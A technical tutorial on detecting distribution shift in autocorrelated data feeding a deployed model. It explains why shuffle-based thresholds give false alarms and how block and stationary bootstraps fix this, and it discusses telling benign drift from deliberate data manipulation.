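# Detecting distribution shift in autocorrelated data: bootstrap thresholds, and telling manipulation from drift

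## Shift detection, serial dependence and false alarms

Distribution shift is a change in the probability distribution of a deployed machine learning model's inputs. A model trained to predict pump failures from last year's vibration readings may become less accurate if a new sensor or a hot summer changes the readings. The operator often learns whether a prediction was right only weeks later, or never, and so may not notice the drop in accuracy. Shift detection works without this information. A statistical test compares recent inputs with older ones and raises an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain.

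The standard tests for distribution shift assume independent records. But each sensor reading or log entry tends to resemble the ones just before it, so two stretches of the same undisturbed series can differ by chance far more than two independent samples would. A threshold meant for independent data then produces many false alarms. Statisticians correct the threshold with bootstraps, which estimate how much a statistic varies by resampling the data. They use versions that take the order of the records into account. Even with a sound threshold, the operator still has the harder problem of telling whether an alarm comes from ordinary change in the world or from somebody tampering with the data.

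### From reference data to an alarm

*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) describes the basic structure that detectors share. The operator sets aside reference data, which are past inputs he believes are free of shift and tampering. The test window contains the most recent inputs, such as the last 500 readings. The detector compares the two samples by computing a test statistic, which grows as the samples look less alike, and raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds a threshold. The operator chooses the threshold to limit the false alarm rate, which is the probability that a single test raises an alarm when nothing has changed. A common limit is 5%.

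The simplest schedule waits for a window to fill with new records, tests it, and starts again. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the documentation for an open-source library of detectors, notes that long windows delay the response to a severe shift, while short ones give unreliable tests. With separate windows, independent records and a 5% false alarm rate per test, the average run length, which is the expected time to the first false alarm, is 20 windows. Testing at every new record requires a different calculation because successive windows share most of their data.

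For a single numerical input, the usual statistic is that of Kolmogorov and Smirnov (KS). The empirical distribution function F(x) of a sample is the share of its values at or below x, and the KS statistic is the largest gap between the functions of the two samples:

D = max over x of |F_ref(x) − F_test(x)|

With 500 independent values on each side, the 5% threshold for D is about 0.085. The detector therefore raises an alarm if the share of readings below any temperature differs by more than 8.5 percentage points between the two sides. D is more sensitive to differences near the middle of the distribution than in its tails, as Lanzante (2021) notes in *Testing for differences between two distributions in the presence of serial correlation*.

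Inputs with many features call for something else. An operator can run a KS test on each feature, but features may keep their separate distributions while the relation between them changes. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records by means of a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two records are. A common estimate of its square is

MMD² = average k within the reference data + average k within the test window − 2 × average k between the two.

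If both samples come from one distribution, a record is about as similar to records in the other sample as to those in its own, and the terms nearly cancel. A popular choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2s²), where s sets how far apart two records can be and still count as similar. With this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

No simple formula gives the threshold for MMD, so practitioners commonly use a permutation test. They pool the reference data and the test window, shuffle the pool, split it into two groups of the original sizes and recompute the statistic. They repeat this a thousand times to see how the statistic varies when group membership means nothing, and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of the results exceed. The test assumes that the pooled records are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally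 likely. The original split is then equivalent to another random shuffle, so its statistic has a 5% chance of landing in the top 5%. Independent records from one distribution meet this assumption, but a time series generally doesn't.

### Benign drift and manipulation

Benign drift is a change in the input distribution that nobody caused in order to deceive the system. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, gives examples. An upstream system may start to report miles as kilometres. A merger may change who opens which files, and a security model may misread the new access patterns as a threat.

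Manipulation is a deliberate change to the inputs, made to mislead the model or its monitor. In *Feature Shift Detection*, Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021) consider an adversary who has taken control of some sensors in a network and can, for instance, replay a previous day's readings in place of the current ones.

After benign drift, the operator recalibrates by correcting the units or retraining the model on fresh data. After manipulation, the operator has to find out which sensors or accounts the intruder controls and take them back, which in the case Kulinski and colleagues study means physical intervention or a hardware reset. Retraining would be the wrong response here because it would teach the model to accept the intruder's data as normal. The NSA guidance calls it "crucial to distinguish" drift from attacks on the data. A KS or MMD alarm cannot make this distinction by itself, because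 the statistic measures only how far apart two samples are.

### Records that depend on earlier records

The autocovariance at lag k, γₖ, is the covariance between Xₜ, the reading at time t, and Xₜ₊ₖ, the reading k steps later. The autocorrelation at lag k is γₖ divided by the variance γ₀. Serial dependence is broader than autocorrelation, because a series can have zero autocorrelation and still be dependent, for example when large swings in either direction tend to follow large swings.

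Air temperature is an example of autocorrelated sensor data. A warm day usually follows another warm day, and Lanzante puts the typical lag-1 autocorrelation of daily surface temperature at about 0.6 to 0.7. Search engine query logs are also serially dependent. A news story brings a surge of similar queries, so during the surge, the next few queries after one about the story are likely to be about it too. Cobb and Van Looveren, who use this example, call such departures from independent sampling "the norm rather than the exception".

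What a statistician can do with such data depends on two further properties, stationarity and weak dependence. A series is stationary if the joint distribution of any stretch of it does not depend on when the stretch begins. Individual values may vary a great deal, but the rules that generate them stay fixed. A stationary series is weakly dependent, or mixing, if the influence of the past dies out as the gap in time grows. Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, use a version that measures, roughly, how much knowing the past changes the distribution of values at least r steps ahead, and this change must shrink to zero as r increases. Without some such condition, even a very long record may amount to a single observation, because all of it may reflect one chance event at the start.

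A daily cycle is a separate complication because it makes the raw series non-stationary. Night readings regularly differ from reference data that cover both day and night. The operator can often correct for this by comparing nights with nights or by subtracting the usual daily profile, but successive readings will still be dependent.

### What shuffling destroys

Suppose a temperature series alternates between an hour above its average and an hour below it. A real half-hour test window may fall entirely within a warm spell, but a shuffled window draws readings from the whole record, so its warm and cool values mostly cancel. The test statistic therefore varies much less across shuffled windows than across real ones, and the threshold comes out too low. Chwialkowski and colleagues make the general point that permuting the time indices breaks the temporal dependence and leads to too many false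 positives. They propose the wild bootstrap as a remedy and measure false positive rates in their experiments.

The size of the error is easy to calculate for a difference in means. Let the two groups contain n and m records, and let S² be the variance of the pooled data. Over all shuffles, the difference between the group means has variance S²(1/n + 1/m), the same as the textbook formula for independent data. Shuffling therefore gives almost exactly the same threshold as assuming independence, and the calculation below applies to both.

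### How far the false alarm rate rises

The simplest model of a dependent series is the first-order autoregressive one, AR(1) for short:

Xₜ − μ = φ(Xₜ₋₁ − μ) + eₜ

Each deviation from the mean μ is φ times the previous deviation, with φ between −1 and 1, plus noise eₜ that is independent of everything earlier. Each additional lag multiplies the covariance by φ, so γₖ = σ²φᵏ, where σ² is the variance of a single reading. With φ = 0.9, the autocorrelation is 0.35 at lag 10 and about 0.005 at lag 50, so the series is weakly dependent in the sense just given.

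Now take the mean of a window of n readings. Its variance is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of readings, divided by n². A window contains n − k pairs at distance k, and each pair counts twice, which gives

Var(mean) = (1/n) × [γ₀ + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) γₖ], with k running from 1 to n − 1.

For independent data every γₖ beyond γ₀ is zero and the familiar σ²/n remains. For a weakly dependent series in a long window, the bracket approaches γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …), the long-run variance. In the AR(1) case the sum is a geometric series, φ + φ² + … = φ/(1 − φ), and so

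Var(mean) ≈ (σ²/n) × [1 + 2φ/(1 − φ)] = (σ²/n) × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

With φ = 0.9 the last factor is 1.9/0.1 = 19. (The exact value for n = 500, including the terms in k/n, is 18.6.) The mean of 500 such readings is about as uncertain as the mean of 500/19, or about 26, independent readings, so the effective sample size is about 26.

A detector that knows μ and σ from a long reference record would ordinarily compute z = (mean − μ)/(σ/√n) for each window and raise an alarm if z lies outside ±1.96, which happens 5% of the time for independent data. Here, however, the standard deviation of z is √19 ≈ 4.36 instead of 1, so the limit of 1.96 is only 1.96/4.36 = 0.45 standard deviations from zero. A normal variable lies further out than that with probability 0.65, so the nominal 5% test raises a false alarm about 65% of the time. With φ = 0.5, the variance of z is 3, the limit is 1.96/1.73 = 1.13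 standard deviations from zero, and the false alarm rate is about 26%.

| φ | Variance factor | Effective size of 500 readings | False alarm rate of a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 269 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 167 | 26% |
| 0.7 | 5.7 | 88 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 26 | 65% |
| 0.95 | 39 | 13 | 75% |

At a false alarm rate of 65% per window, the average run length drops from 20 windows to one or two. Estimating μ from a shorter reference record does not help, since dependence inflates the variance of the reference mean by the same factor. Longer windows do not help either, because the factor does not depend on n. A window of 5,000 readings has a less variable mean but a proportionally tighter threshold, so the false alarm rate does not change.

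Faster sampling is no way out. If an AR(1) sensor with φ = 0.9 reports twice as often, the correlation between neighbouring readings rises to √0.9 ≈ 0.95 and the factor doubles to 38. The same period now yields 1,000 readings, and they are still worth about 26 independent ones. Only a longer period adds information. (A negative φ has the opposite effect: high and low readings alternate, the window mean is steadier than the formula for independent data implies, and the test raises too few alarms.)

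The KS test has much the same problem. Lanzante simulated AR(1) series and measured how often the ordinary KS test rejected at the 5% level when a version calibrated by simulation did not. The rate reached roughly 30 to 50% at autocorrelations he considers plausible for daily temperature. The two versions disagreed in this way about a quarter of the time on real daily temperatures from Central Park in New York, although the true answer for each of those comparisons is unknown.

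Replacing n with the effective sample size in the usual KS formula tends to overcorrect for autocorrelation. For two windows of 500 readings with φ = 0.9, it raises the threshold for D from 0.085 to about 0.36. Lanzante found that in about 5 to 10% of the synthetic cases, this method misses differences that the simulated threshold detects. At least part of the reason is that a series has no single effective sample size. The KS statistic uses the share of readings below some value x, and in a Gaussian series, whether a reading falls below x is less persistent than the reading itself. At the median, with φ = 0.9, the variance factor for that share is about 13, compared with 19 for the mean. The effective sample size formula also assumes an AR(1) series, which rules out sensors with a strong oscillation. These are good reasons to estimate the threshold by resampling the actual series.

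### A wandering series has not shifted

In the example with φ = 0.9, the coefficient, the noise distribution and the long-run mean stay fixed, and the series is stationary however far it strays. The mean of a 500-reading window has a standard deviation of about 0.19σ, so window means that far from the long-run mean are routine. A plot of such data can easily suggest a trend. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) shows a simulated stationary series with slow mixing that drifts upward for long periods.

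For this sensor, a threshold with an actual false alarm rate of 5% lies 0.38σ from the mean, while the independent-data formula puts it at 0.09σ. The wider threshold makes the test less sensitive. If the true mean moves by 0.2σ, the test would detect the move more than 99% of the time with 500 independent readings, but it detects it about 18% of the time with the dependent ones. No choice of threshold can recover the difference, because the window holds too little information about the mean.

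The dependence can change while the distribution of single readings stays the same. For example, a valve that starts to stick may produce the usual pressures in longer runs. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026), a review, treats this as a separate detection target, which requires comparing the joint distribution of readings at chosen lags. A detector aimed at single readings should ideally ignore such a change, but one calibrated for independent data may raise an alarm. In the simulations of *Distributional change point analysis* (2026), the competing methods held their 5% false alarm rate on independent data but reported a change in every no-change sample in the two settings with complex dependence. The paper's explanation is that these methods can mistake a change in the temporal dynamics for a change in distribution.

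Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data*, object to stationarity as the standard because an operator sees only one series, whereas stationarity describes an average over all the series that might have occurred. They construct a stationary process that takes the value 1 or −1 with equal probability and switches sign exactly once, at a random moment, so every realisation contains an obvious jump. In a second example, the rule that links inputs to labels is redrawn at random every N steps. They call this process stationary too, but in a weaker sense than the one defined above. A single record has the same distribution at every time, although the joint distribution of neighbouring records depends on whether a redraw falls between them. Records more than N steps apart are independent, yet a model fitted to one stretch can fail on the next.

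The objection is sound, and it concerns time scales. If N is an hour and the reference data span a year, the redrawing is part of normal behaviour, and a good threshold allows for it. If N is a year and the reference data span a month, the next redrawing will look like a shift, and for the model it is one. The operator can call an excursion ordinary wandering only if the reference data cover enough time to include many excursions of the same kind, because resampling cannot supply variation that is absent from the reference data.

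## Setting a threshold with block and stationary bootstraps

An operator can correct for serial dependence without resampling by thinning the series, averaging it in batches, or fitting a time-series model and testing the residuals. Each method is simple and can bring the false alarm rate close to 5%, but each has drawbacks, which the AR(1) sensor with φ = 0.9 illustrates.

### Thinning, batching and residuals

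Thinning keeps only every k-th reading. Readings k steps apart have correlation φᵏ, so the earlier formula for the variance factor applies with φᵏ in place of φ. If the operator keeps every tenth reading of a 500-reading window, neighbouring kept values still have a correlation of 0.35, and a nominal 5% test of the mean raises a false alarm 17% of the time. If he keeps every thirtieth, the rate falls to 6%, but the 17 remaining readings are equivalent to only about 15 independent ones, compared with about 26 for the full window.

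Batching averages the readings in consecutive groups and treats each average as one observation. Ten batches of 50 readings have the same overall mean as the full window, and neighbouring batch means have a correlation of only about 0.12. If the operator estimates their variance from the ten values and uses the t distribution, his false alarm rate is about 7%. However, averaging hides whatever happens inside a batch. If a sensor begins to flicker between high and low readings from one second to the next, its batch means may stay almost unchanged. Averages also tend towards a normal distribution, which makes it hard to detect a change in the skewness or tails of the readings.

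The third remedy comes from quality control, where engineers plot a statistic over time on a control chart and react when it crosses a control limit. For an autocorrelated process they often plot the residuals of a fitted model. In the AR(1) case the residual is

rₜ = (Xₜ − μ) − φ(Xₜ₋₁ − μ),

which equals the noise term eₜ if the model is right. The residuals are then independent and the standard thresholds apply.

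Testing residuals depends heavily on the fitted model. Suppose the operator estimates φ as 0.85 instead of 0.9, a typical error with about a hundred readings. The residuals then have a variance factor of 2.2, and a nominal 5% test of their mean raises false alarms 19% of the time. Using residuals also changes what the test detects. After a lasting rise of one σ, the first residual goes up by the full σ but each later one by only 0.1σ, because the model predicts a high reading from the high reading before it. A chart that judges residuals one at a time therefore has its best chance of catching the shift at the first residual. Residuals also respond to a sticking valve, even though it changes only the dependence between readings.

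Records that have many features or are not numeric may be too difficult to model well. Chen (2019), in *Change-point detection for multivariate and non-Euclidean data with local dependency*, gives the example of a social network observed over time, and considers it unrealistic in many such applications to remove the dependence first. Block methods leave the dependence in the data and reproduce it in the resamples.

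### The moving block and circular block bootstraps

Chen credits the moving block bootstrap to Künsch (1989) and, independently, to Liu and Singh (1992). A series of n readings contains n − L + 1 overlapping blocks of L consecutive readings. The statistician draws blocks at random, with replacement, joins them end to end until the new series has at least n readings, and cuts off any excess.

The block bootstrap preserves all dependence within a block, including non-linear dependence, but it places unrelated readings next to each other where blocks join. If blocks have length L, two readings k < L steps apart in the new series come from the same block with probability 1 − k/L. The autocovariance at lag k therefore shrinks from γₖ to about (1 − k/L)γₖ, and it disappears at lags of L or more.

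The resampled series therefore understates the long-run variance. For φ = 0.9, the true value is 19σ². Blocks of 50 readings reproduce 15.4σ², or 81% of the true value, and blocks of 10 reproduce 38%. With a long reference record, the false alarm rate for the mean of a 500-reading window is about 7% with blocks of 50 and 22% with blocks of 10, compared with 65% for the threshold that assumes independent data. The rate depends heavily on block length, which the next section covers.

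The moving block bootstrap also undersamples the ends of the series. The first reading is in only one of the possible blocks, while a reading in the middle is in L of them. Politis and Romano's circular block bootstrap (1992) joins the end of the series to its beginning, so a block can start anywhere and every reading is equally likely to appear. This adds another artificial join, between the last reading and the first, inside some blocks. If the series has a trend, or stops halfway through a daily cycle, the jump there can be large.

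### The stationary bootstrap, with a draw by hand

With blocks of fixed length, the joins always fall after positions L, 2L, 3L and so on. Readings 1 and 2 of the new series always come from one block, while readings L and L + 1 never do. The resampled series is therefore not stationary, even if the original was. Politis and Romano's stationary bootstrap (1994) solves this by making the block lengths random. Vegetabile, Molet and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Entropy Rate of Finite Markov Chains*, set out the steps:

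1. Pick a starting position uniformly from the n positions in the series.
2. Draw a block length from a geometric distribution with parameter p. The mean length is 1/p.
3. Copy that many consecutive readings, continuing from the beginning if the block runs past the end.
4. Repeat with a new start and a new length until the copy has at least n readings, and keep the first n.

Equivalently, after copying each reading, the statistician moves to the next one with probability 1 − p or jumps to a random position with probability p. Because the chance of a join is the same at every step, the new series is stationary given the data.

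Suppose a temperature sensor has produced these twelve readings:

20.1, 20.4, 20.9, 21.3, 21.0, 20.6, 20.2, 19.7, 19.4, 19.6, 19.9, 20.0

Let p = 1/4, for a mean block length of 4. One draw might go as follows.

| Start | Length drawn | Positions copied | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 21.3, 21.0, 20.6 |
| 11 | 4 | 11, 12, 1, 2 | 19.9, 20.0, 20.1, 20.4 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 19.4 |
| 6 | 6 | 6, 7, 8, 9 (then cut) | 20.6, 20.2, 19.7, 19.4 |

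The second block runs past the end of the series and continues from position 1. The last block should have six readings but is cut to four, because only four places remain. The new series contains readings 6 and 9 twice and omits readings 3 and 10. In the original, neighbouring readings never differ by more than 0.5 degrees. At the three joins between blocks, they differ by 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2 degrees. Every block method disrupts the series at the joins to some extent.

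Under the stationary bootstrap, two readings k steps apart stay in the same block with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. For φ = 0.9 and a mean block length of 50, it reproduces 84% of the long-run variance, slightly more than fixed blocks of 50 do. Its occasional very long blocks preserve dependence at lags that fixed blocks cut off.

### Softening the joins

The tapered block bootstrap of Paparoditis and Politis (2001) reduces the jumps between blocks. It subtracts the mean of the series and multiplies the values in each block by weights that are largest in the middle and fall towards zero at both ends, so the values on both sides of a join are close to the mean. It then rescales the result so that the weights do not reduce the overall variance. If the blocks are long compared with the range of the dependence, the tapered version reproduces the long-run variance more accurately than plain blocks do,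 because it better preserves the dependence at short lags.

However, tapering changes the readings. If a valve sensor reports only 0 or 1, its resampled readings would include values in between. This does little harm if the statistic is a mean, but the KS statistic depends on the whole distribution. Plain blocks copy every reading exactly, so they are safer for the KS statistic unless the statistician adapts the taper to it.

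### From resamples to a threshold

These algorithms give a threshold for any two-sample statistic, such as the KS statistic or MMD. Suppose the reference data contain n records, the test window contains m, and the operator wants a false alarm rate of α.

1. Choose the source, which is the stretch of data from which to draw blocks, and a block length.
2. Draw a pseudo-reference of n records from the source by one of the block methods.
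3. Draw a pseudo-window of m records from the same source with fresh blocks.
4. Compute the statistic on the two, exactly as for the real data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 B times and sort the results.
6. Set the threshold at the 1 − α quantile. With B = 999 and α = 5%, this is the 950th smallest value.

Both pseudo-samples come from one source, so any difference between them is due to chance. Their lengths have to match those of the real samples because a short window varies more than a long one. The number of repetitions matters less than the block length. With 999 repetitions, the random choice of blocks moves the actual false alarm rate by about 0.7 percentage points in either direction. More repetitions can make this error as small as the operator likes, but they don't restore the dependence lost where blocks join.

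Drawing the two samples separately treats them as independent. A test window often begins where the reference data stop, so its first readings depend on the last reference readings. The operator can leave a gap between the reference data and the test window, or draw a single bootstrap series of n + m records and split it after the first n. If both samples are much longer than the range of the dependence, the choice makes little difference.

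### Reference data alone or pooled with the test window

The bootstrap can resample from the reference data alone, or from the reference data and the test window pooled together. If nothing has changed, both give similar thresholds. If the data have shifted, pooling raises the threshold and makes the shift harder to detect.

Suppose the reference and test samples each contain 500 readings with φ = 0.9, the blocks are 50 readings long, and the mean has risen by one σ in the test window. If the bootstrap draws blocks only from the reference data, the 5% threshold for the difference in means is about 0.49σ, and the test detects the shift 97% of the time. If it draws from the pooled data instead, half of the available blocks come from the test window, where the mean is higher. A pseudo-window of ten blocks may then contain seven raised blocks while the pseudo-reference contains three. Such chance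 differences raise the threshold to about 0.66σ, and the test detects the shift 90% of the time.

Longer blocks make this worse, since fewer of them fit into a window and the accidental differences grow. With blocks of 100 readings, the detection rate falls to roughly 76% when the threshold comes from the pool, compared with 96% when it comes from the reference data alone. Gade and Rodu (2023), in *Change Point Detection with Conceptors*, describe a related effect: as the block length increases, the resampled values of their statistic vary less and move closer to the observed value, so choosing a block length means trading power against control of false alarms. They fit recurrent neural networks to a baseline stretch and search the rest of the series for a change. They resample blocks only from the later data and leave the baseline unchanged, so they don't have to refit the networks. But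 any change is in the later data, so their threshold has the same drawback as pooling.

Using only the reference data also lets the operator compute the threshold once and store it, instead of resampling for every new window. An intruder who controls the test window then can't influence the threshold. If the test window were pooled with the reference data, the intruder could raise the threshold by feeding in large, slow swings.

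Still, if the reference data are too short, the test window may contain ordinary variation worth including. Pooling raises the threshold less when the reference data are much longer than the window. In the example above, having 5,000 reference readings reduces the increase from 34% to about 13%. For a deployed model with a long, trusted record, the reference data alone are the better source. Pooling suits an analyst who has a single series and doesn't know whether any part of it is undisturbed.

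### Resampling whole records

When each record has several features, the statistician draws one set of starting positions for all the features and copies whole records. Drawing separate blocks for each feature would preserve each feature's dependence over time but destroy the relations between features.

Suppose two temperature sensors in the same room have a correlation of 0.9 at equal times, and an operator monitors their average. The sensors nearly always err in the same direction, but if the bootstrap resamples each one separately, their errors partly cancel. The threshold is then too low, and a nominal 5% test raises false alarms about 15% of the time, even if the blocks handle the dependence over time perfectly. If the operator instead monitors the difference between the sensors, separate resampling makes that difference vary much more than it really does. The threshold ends up more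 than three times too high, and a fault in one sensor could go unnoticed. Separate resampling also causes problems for MMD on whole records, because it produces combinations of values that never occur.

Barigozzi, Cho and Fryzlewicz (2018), in *Simultaneous multiple change-point and factor analysis for high-dimensional time series*, depart from this rule in one place. They describe many series, such as the returns on hundreds of shares, as combinations of a few common factors plus a remainder specific to each series. They apply the stationary bootstrap to the remainders jointly, with the same blocks for all series, but to each factor separately. Resampling the factors separately is defensible because the method constructs them to be uncorrelated at equal times. However, one factor may still be correlated with earlier values of another, and separate blocks lose that correlation. Barigozzi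 and colleagues do not prove that their bootstrap is valid, but use simulations to show that it performs well.

### Shuffling blocks without replacement

Chen's circular block permutation is closer to the ordinary permutation test. It joins the ends of the series, picks a random starting point, cuts the circle into consecutive blocks of length L, and shuffles the blocks, so each record appears exactly once. The random start makes each record equally likely to land in any position.

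Chen prefers shuffling to a bootstrap because the test statistic is computed from a graph that shuffling leaves unchanged. The graph connects similar records, for instance by the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all of them. For each possible time of change, Chen counts the links between records before and after it. If the distribution changed at that time, records resemble others on their own side and few links cross. Shuffling changes only the positions of the records, so the graph stays the same. A bootstrap would duplicate some records and omit others, which would require rebuilding the graph each time. The fixed graph also allowed Chen to derive approximate formulas for the p-value, which make shuffling unnecessary on series of a few hundred records or more.

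He tested the method on series of 200 records with ten features each and an autocorrelation of 0.1. Even this weak dependence made the ordinary permutation test reject too often, and shuffling in blocks of five corrected this. The block version had almost as much power as the ordinary test. When the mean shifted halfway through independent data, the block version detected the shift in 77.9% of simulations, compared with 79.1% for the ordinary test. On the autocorrelated data, the block version detected it in 77.5%.

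These results provide little evidence about sensors whose readings are strongly autocorrelated. At an autocorrelation of 0.1, the variance factor is only 1.2, and short blocks capture nearly all of the long-run variance. At 0.9, blocks of five readings would capture about 22% of it, so much longer blocks would be needed. But a series of 200 records contains only four blocks of 50, which can be arranged in just 24 ways for each starting point.

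### Local thresholds in SCAN

Setting a threshold from a single reference record assumes that the series varies by the same amount throughout. *SCAN* (Prabashwara, Menéndez and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and computes a separate threshold at each point tested. The method searches a complete recorded series of single readings for changes in distribution, so an operator could use it to check a reference record but not, as it stands, to monitor live data.

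SCAN divides the series into windows of w readings and compares each window with the next by a distance between their empirical distributions. To set the threshold, it pools the two windows, draws 400 tapered block resamples of length 2w, cuts each in half and computes the same distance between the halves. If the distance between the original windows exceeds the threshold, SCAN marks the pair and searches it for the most likely change point. It repeats this for seven window sizes and keeps a change point if at least half of them support it.

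The block length is about the cube root of 2w, where w is the number of readings in each window. For windows of 500 readings, this gives blocks of 10, which is short when a sensor's readings are strongly autocorrelated. At φ = 0.9, plain blocks of that length reproduce 38% of the long-run variance, and tapering does not raise that percentage. Underestimating the variance lowers the threshold, while pooling the two windows raises it when a change is present.

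A second difficulty is that 400 resamples are too few to resolve a very small tail. SCAN allows for repeated testing, which a later section covers, by dividing α by the number of comparisons M and taking the 1 − α/M quantile. If α is 5% and M is above 20, that quantile is the largest of the 400 values. Even an accurate bootstrap then has a 1 in 401 chance of a false mark at each comparison, however large M is. A million readings in windows of 500 give 1,999 comparisons, and so about five false marks on average, although the correction was meant to keep the chance of any false mark to 5%. Reaching that level would take about 40,000 resamples per comparison. In practice, the vote among window sizes has to remove the extra false marks.

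Prabashwara and colleagues tested SCAN on simulated series of up to a million readings, including an AR(1) series with coefficient 0.7. Its estimated segments closely matched the true ones wherever the dependence was short-range, while competing methods with fixed penalties tended to report too many changes under dependence. The shifts were large, though. Means moved by 2 to 6 units, and the noise terms had a standard deviation of 1. With long memory, where autocorrelation dies out too slowly for the theory to apply, SCAN also reported more false changes, and requiring more votes reduced them.

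On about 40,000 motion-sensor readings of a person walking, jogging and standing, SCAN found 37 changes where human annotators had marked 38. Its F₁ score, which combines the share of reported changes that are real with the share of real changes reported, was 0.80. The paper proves that SCAN finds the right number of changes in the limit of long series, but only for fixed thresholds of a suitable size. It leaves open whether the proof extends to the bootstrap thresholds that the software uses.

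### When the monitored score comes from a fitted model

So far the statistic has depended only on the data, but an operator may instead monitor a quantity that a trained model produces, such as its error. The model's parameters are estimated from a finite training sample, and the estimation errors affect every later score in the same direction. Resampling the scores of one fitted model does not capture this variation.

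Wu and Apley (2025), in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, treat the problem for a chart that monitors the relation between inputs and labels. For each new record they compute the score vector, the gradient of the record's log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. It shows in which direction the record would pull the parameters if the model could learn from it. Over the training data the pulls cancel and the average score is zero. If the relation between inputs and labels changes, new records tend to pull the same way. The chart tracks a running average

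zᵢ = λsᵢ + (1 − λ)zᵢ₋₁,

where sᵢ is the score of the i-th new record and λ is a small weight, and it raises an alarm when the average is too far from zero. Computing the scores requires labels, so the chart is of no use where labels never arrive.

Even without a change, the scores of new records do not average to exactly zero, because the fitted parameters differ slightly from the true ones. To include this error in the control limit, Wu and Apley use two nested loops. In the outer loop, they draw a bootstrap sample of n records from the n training records and refit the model. The sample leaves out about 36.8% of the training records, which serve as future data. In the inner loop, they draw scores from these left-out records and compute the running average. They refit the model 100 times and simulate 200 future series for each fit.

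The left-out records introduce an error of their own. They number only 0.368n, so their average score differs by chance from the average over all possible records. This adds a term 1/(0.368n), or 2.72/n, to the variance of the simulated running average. After many records, and in units of the variance of a single score, the two variances are

- for real future data: λ/(2 − λ) + 1/n
- for the simulated data: λ/(2 − λ) + 3.72/n.

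The "632-like" correction divides the simulated running average by the square root of the ratio of these variances. Before the correction, the simulated variance is 25% too large with λ = 0.01 and n = 2,000. Wu and Apley report in the main text that the uncorrected limit is typically far too large, so an operator who omitted the correction would miss changes rather than receive extra alarms. They write in their abstract that the uncorrected nested bootstrap underestimates variability, which contradicts their own derivation.

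In a linear example with 2,000 training records and a target false alarm rate of 0.1% per record, the corrected limit kept the rate close to the target. An earlier method, which fits the model to half of the data and sets the limit with the other half, had a false alarm rate above 6%. The comparison uses only 50 simulated series, which is a small number for such a rare event, but the gap between the two methods is wide.

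Wu and Apley state that the method assumes both the training records and the future records are independent, and both loops draw single records rather than blocks. Their second example, two masses connected by springs and sampled every hundredth of a second, has strongly dependent inputs, but for this example they report only how soon the chart detected a change, not a false alarm rate.

The limit can still be valid when the inputs are dependent. In a regression, the score is essentially the prediction error multiplied by the inputs. If the model is right and its errors are independent, the scores at the true parameters are uncorrelated over time even when the inputs are not. But a model that misses a slow seasonal effect makes errors of the same sign for weeks, so its scores are autocorrelated too. The operator would then have to draw blocks in both loops and derive the correction again,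 using the long-run variance of the scores instead of their ordinary variance.

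## Choosing the block length and checking the threshold

Short bootstrap blocks lose dependence where they are joined, which makes the threshold too low. Long blocks preserve the dependence, but a reference record contains few separate long blocks, so the threshold varies a lot from one record to another.

### What short blocks lose

A block bootstrap in effect estimates the long-run variance by a weighted sum of autocovariances. The weights are the same-block probabilities given earlier: 1 − k/L for fixed blocks, a straight line down to zero, and (1 − 1/L)ᵏ for the stationary bootstrap with mean length L, a geometric decline. For an AR(1) series the weighted sums are

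- fixed blocks: V = σ² × [(1 + φ)/(1 − φ) − 2φ(1 − φᴸ)/(L(1 − φ)²)]
- stationary bootstrap: V = σ² × (1 + qφ)/(1 − qφ), where q = 1 − 1/L.

With φ = 0.9 and L = 20, fixed blocks give 11.1σ² and the stationary bootstrap gives 12.8σ², compared with the true 19σ².

The threshold for a nominal 5% test of a window mean is 1.96 bootstrap standard deviations, or 1.96 × √(V/(19σ²)) true standard deviations. For fixed blocks of length 20, this is 1.96 × √(11.1/19) = 1.50 true standard deviations, so the actual false alarm rate is 13.4%.

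| Block length | Fixed: share of long-run variance | Fixed: false alarm rate | Stationary: share of long-run variance | Stationary: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 65% | 5% | 65% |
| 10 | 38% | 22.5% | 50% | 16.5% |
| 20 | 58% | 13.4% | 67% | 10.8% |
| 50 | 81% | 7.7% | 84% | 7.3% |
| 100 | 91% | 6.2% | 91% | 6.1% |

These rates assume a long window and a reference record so long that its sampling error is negligible. For a 500-reading window, the rates are a few tenths of a percentage point lower.

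The advantage of the stationary bootstrap shrinks as the blocks get longer. With either method the missing variance approaches G/L, where G is the sum of |k|γₖ over all positive and negative lags, so doubling the block length roughly halves the missing variance. Here G = 2φσ²/(1 − φ)² = 180σ², so blocks of 100 lose about 1.8σ² out of 19σ².

### What long blocks cost

The table shows averages over many possible reference records, but an operator has only one. Any chance peculiarities in that record affect the threshold for as long as he uses it. Nordman (2009), in *A Note on the Stationary Bootstrap's Variance*, gives the size of this error. For overlapping fixed blocks, the estimated long-run variance has a standard deviation of about √(4L/3n) times the true value, where n is the length of the reference record.

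With n = 10,000 and blocks of 100, the variance estimate has a relative standard deviation of 12%. An estimate one standard deviation too low gives a false alarm rate of about 8%, and one that much too high gives about 5%. With blocks of 500, the relative standard deviation is 26%. If the test window is also 500 readings long, each pseudo-window is a single stretch of the record, which has only 20 non-overlapping stretches of that length. Judging by the variance alone, about one record in three would give a false alarm rate above 10% or below 3%.

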